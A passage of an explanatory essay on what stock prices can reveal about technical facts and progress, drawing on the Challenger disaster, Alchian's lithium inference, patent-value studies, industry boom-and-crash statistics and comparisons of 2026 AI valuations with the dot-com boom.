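Progress in ordinary computers caused part of the trouble. Workstations from companies such as Sun became fast enough to run Lisp at a much lower price, which would probably have ruined Symbolics even if expert systems had flourished. But expert systems had serious problems. Specialists struggled to put their knowledge into rules, and the programs failed on cases the rules didn't cover. XCON grew to some 10,000 rules, which Digital's staff had to revise constantly.

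Investors who gave up on these companies were right about expert systems, but the share prices were a poor guide to AI as a whole. In 1986, researchers popularized a better way to train neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI models. Share prices could not reflect the promise of that work because hardly any listed company's profits depended on it.

EconoFact suggests that a newer technology could replace today's language models, as railways replaced canals. Shares in the leading AI developers might then collapse just as AI began to improve faster.

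### When investors detected a technical fact

Investors have sometimes quickly identified a technical problem. On 28 January 1986 the US space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. A presidential commission took more than four months to conclude that seals in the booster rockets had lost their resilience in the cold. In *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, Maloney and Mulherin (2003) found that investors had apparently singled out the rockets' maker, Morton Thiokol, on the day of the accident.

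| Company | Part in the shuttle programme | Share of sales from NASA | Share price that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | Booster rockets | 18.2% | −11.9% |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | 11.0% | −3.3% |
| Rockwell | Shuttle and main engines | 11.9% | −2.5% |
| Lockheed | Ground support | 8.5% | −2.1% |

Morton Thiokol depended on NASA more than the others did, but Maloney and Mulherin calculate that this would explain a fall of only about 4.5%. The company lost about $200 million in market value, close to their rough estimate of what the disaster eventually cost it. Most of that cost was profit it lost by dropping out of the bidding for a new rocket contract.

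Prices pointed less clearly to Morton Thiokol earlier in the day. The New York Stock Exchange halted trading in its shares 13 minutes after the accident because there were too many sellers. When trading resumed at 12:36, the shares were down 6%, but those of Martin Marietta, which made the fuel tank, were down 8%. Comparing prices at that moment would have suggested that the fuel tank was to blame. Morton Thiokol's shares then kept falling while the others recovered.

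Morton Thiokol's engineers knew about the problem with the seals and had advised against launching that morning. But Maloney and Mulherin found no record of company insiders selling shares that day, and could not work out who brought the information to the market. Junior employees did not have to report their trades, so some may have sold without it appearing in the records.

Traders may also have guessed correctly by luck. A random guess among four suspects is right one time in four, and economists would probably not have written about this case if investors had picked the wrong company. Another study, *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency*, found that investors identified Morton Thiokol within days, but it covers the same accident, so it can't rule out luck.

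The economist Armen Alchian used share prices to work out which material fuelled the new hydrogen bomb. His colleagues at RAND, a research organization that advised the US government, had refused to tell him. *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014) describes how Alchian looked up which companies produced the likely metals, followed their share prices and concluded in a memo that the fuel was lithium. RAND had him withdraw the memo within days. The bomb that the United States tested on 1 March 1954 did use a lithium compound as fuel.

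The evidence was weaker than Alchian remembered. Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, collected prices from old newspapers and found that shares in the Lithium Corporation of America rose only a little over 20% between August and December 1953. Alchian had recalled a rise from $2 or $3 to about $13. The large gains came in 1954. Newhard found that the shares rose 48% in the three weeks after the test and 461% over the whole year.

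Struby's event study supports Alchian's conclusion, but not very firmly. By mid-November 1953, the shares' returns were unusually high compared with those from January to July. If the comparison period ends in June instead, the result is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. If the comparison period also includes data from after the test, the gains are mostly not statistically significant until late March 1954.

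The company's shares may also have risen because, on 30 November, it reported revenue per share eight times as high as a year earlier. Some of that revenue may have come from government orders for the bomb programme, in which case investors could have reacted to the orders without knowing what the lithium was for. They could also have read in *Popular Science* in 1952 that lithium might be used in hydrogen bombs.

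In both cases, the question was about a specific fact and had only a few possible answers. Somebody already knew the answer, and it directly affected the profits of a listed company. Whether an AI developer's latest training run has failed is a similar question, particularly now that the public can trade Anthropic's shares. Whether AI will improve faster in 2028 than in 2026 is a different kind of question, because nobody knows the answer yet and it would affect hundreds of companies in different ways.

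### What share prices show about patents

Patents allow a much larger test than a single accident or bomb. In *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017) studied 1.8 million patents granted to US companies between 1926 and 2010. They measured how each company's shares moved relative to the market over the three days starting when the patent office announced the grant. For example, shares in the biotechnology company Genex rose 67% after it won a patent on a type of engineered protein. Later, 775 other patents cited it.

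Across the whole sample, patents that investors seemed to value more highly later received more citations. The researchers repeated the analysis 500 times, each time giving every patent a random date in the same year. The real link was much stronger than the links in these random versions, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

But the link is weak. One extra citation is associated with a rise of 0.1% to 3.2% in a patent's estimated value, depending on what else the researchers control for. They also estimate that news about the patent accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in share returns over the three days. A link this weak can be detected across 1.8 million patents, but it would be very hard to find in the 30 to 47 releases that studies of AI models have used.

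A company's share price also reflects part of a patent's value before the grant. Kogan and colleagues assume that investors see a 56% chance of approval, so approval of a $100 million patent should add only $44 million to the company's value.

Commercial value and scientific influence can differ widely. IBM patented a system that let airline passengers reserve a place in the queue for the toilet. Later patents cited it 21 times, which put it in the top fifth of that year's patents by citations. But IBM's shares slipped slightly when the patent was granted, and the company eventually let it lapse.

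Arora, Belenzon and colleagues found in *Revisiting Stock Market Signals as a Lens for Patent Valuation* (2024) that these estimates tend to be too low for the most valuable patents and too high for the least valuable. They advise against using them to compare groups of patents, such as those based on scientific research and those that aren't, because the method assumes that both groups have the same average value. They still consider the estimates suitable for studying how a patent's value relates to what happens to it later, if researchers allow for the extra uncertainty.

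Kogan and colleagues also combined their estimates into an index of innovation for the whole economy. It was high in the 1920s, 1960s and 1990s, when technology advanced rapidly, and rises in the index tended to come before faster growth in output. The index comes quite close to measuring the pace of technology from share prices. But those decades also had stock market booms, and the method multiplies each price reaction by the company's market value. If a bubble doubled all share prices, the same percentage reactions would make every patent look twice as valuable.

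### How often booms end in a crash

Histories of railways and the internet can't show how often booms end badly, because people chose to write about those booms after they had ended badly. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017), in *Bubbles for Fama*, avoided this problem by looking for every large boom in a US industry between 1928 and 2012, regardless of how it ended. They found 40 cases in which an industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points.

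In 21 of the 40 booms, the shares fell by 40% or more at some point in the next two years. The chance of such a crash for any industry over any two years was 14%. The chance rose with the size of the boom, from 20% after a gain of at least 50% to 53% after at least 100% and 80% after at least 150%.

But selling as soon as prices had doubled would not have helped investors on average. The 40 industries returned about zero over the next two years, about the same as the whole market. Some booms continued, including one in health-care shares, which doubled between April 1976 and April 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year for three years. Even in the 21 cases that ended in a crash, prices first rose another 30% on average.

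Several warning signs made a crash more likely. Prices had become more volatile, much of the rise had come in the second of the two years, and newer companies had gained more than older ones. More companies had issued new shares, and the whole stock market was expensive.

Sales growth did not help predict crashes in the United States, because it was high in all the booms. In a sample of 107 booms in other countries, 53 ended in a crash, and returns tended to be lower after faster sales growth. Nvidia's rapid revenue growth is therefore little reassurance about its share price.

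One of the warning signs that Greenwood and colleagues measured was the percentage of companies in an industry that had issued shares. Anthropic's record share sale in November 2026 would hardly affect that percentage, because Anthropic is only one company.

The 40 booms also provide less evidence than 40 separate booms would, because four were parts of the technology boom of the late 1990s and several others belonged to the boom that ended in 1929. Some, such as those in coal and precious metals, had little to do with new technology. Greenwood and colleagues did not measure technical progress, so their results show how often prices crash after a boom, but not how often the technology keeps advancing despite a crash.

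### Share prices in 2026 and in 2000

By most measures, technology shares were cheaper in 2026 than at the peak of the dot-com boom, though the market as a whole was nearly as expensive as it had been then. The first three rows below come from The Next Web and describe the first half of 2026. The last comes from Ren and Reinicke, writing in January.

| Measure | Dot-com boom | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
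| S&P 500 price relative to average profits over ten years | 44 | 38–40 |
| Technology share prices relative to expected profits | 50 | 30 |
| Ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 | 27% | 36–40% |
| Leading equipment maker's share price relative to the past year's profits | Over 200 (Cisco) | Under 50 (Nvidia) |

The measure in the first row is the cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio, or CAPE, which divides the share price by average inflation-adjusted profits per share over ten years. It makes fast-growing companies look expensive. If a company's profits rise steadily from $1 to $10 a share over ten years, they average $5.50. If its shares then cost $200, its CAPE is 36, although the price is only 20 times the latest year's profits.

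Interest rates also make the 2026 figure less alarming. Dividing one by the CAPE gives a rough yearly return from profits, which was 2.3% at the dot-com peak and about 2.6% in the first half of 2026. In early 2000 investors could earn over 4% a year above inflation from ten-year US government bonds, so shares looked like a very poor deal. In late 2026 comparable bonds yielded about 2.5% to 3% above inflation.

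The third row is less worrying than it looks. Paul Marsh, a London Business School professor cited by Ren and Reinicke, calculates that railways made up 63% of the US stock market's value in 1900. Technology companies made up 37% at the end of 2024.

The biggest difference from 2000 is that the leading companies make large profits. Nvidia earned over $120 billion in its 2026 financial year. But its customers could cut the data-centre spending that produces those profits, as telecom companies cut their orders from Cisco. John Higgins, an analyst at Capital Economics, distinguishes between a bubble in share prices and one in the profits behind them, The Next Web reports. If Nvidia's profits are temporarily high, its shares are more expensive than they appear in the table. If those profits halved, a price of 45 times profits would become 90 times.

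The contrast with 2000 has also weakened over the year. The Next Web reports that Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had $350 billion left after investment in their latest financial years. But by late 2026, most US hyperscalers were spending more than they took in.

Ren and Reinicke report that Michael Hartnett, a strategist at Bank of America, looked at ten stock market bubbles since 1900 and found that prices rose by an average of 244% before the peak. The Nasdaq 100 had risen 130% in the three years to the end of 2025. Because the sample leaves out every boom that never became a bubble, this comparison doesn't show that AI shares had further to rise or that they were bound to crash.

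The choice of technologies is biased too, because people still discuss railway, internet and solar shares only because those technologies eventually succeeded. Investors have probably abandoned many others that had stopped improving, but few people write histories of those. We know from the famous cases that shares can collapse during rapid progress, but we can't use them to estimate how often a collapse is a sign that progress has stalled.

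Railway lines and optical fibre remained useful for decades, so later companies could buy them cheaply after a crash and build on them. AI chips may be worth using for only about five years, so companies would have much less time to benefit from a glut after an AI crash.
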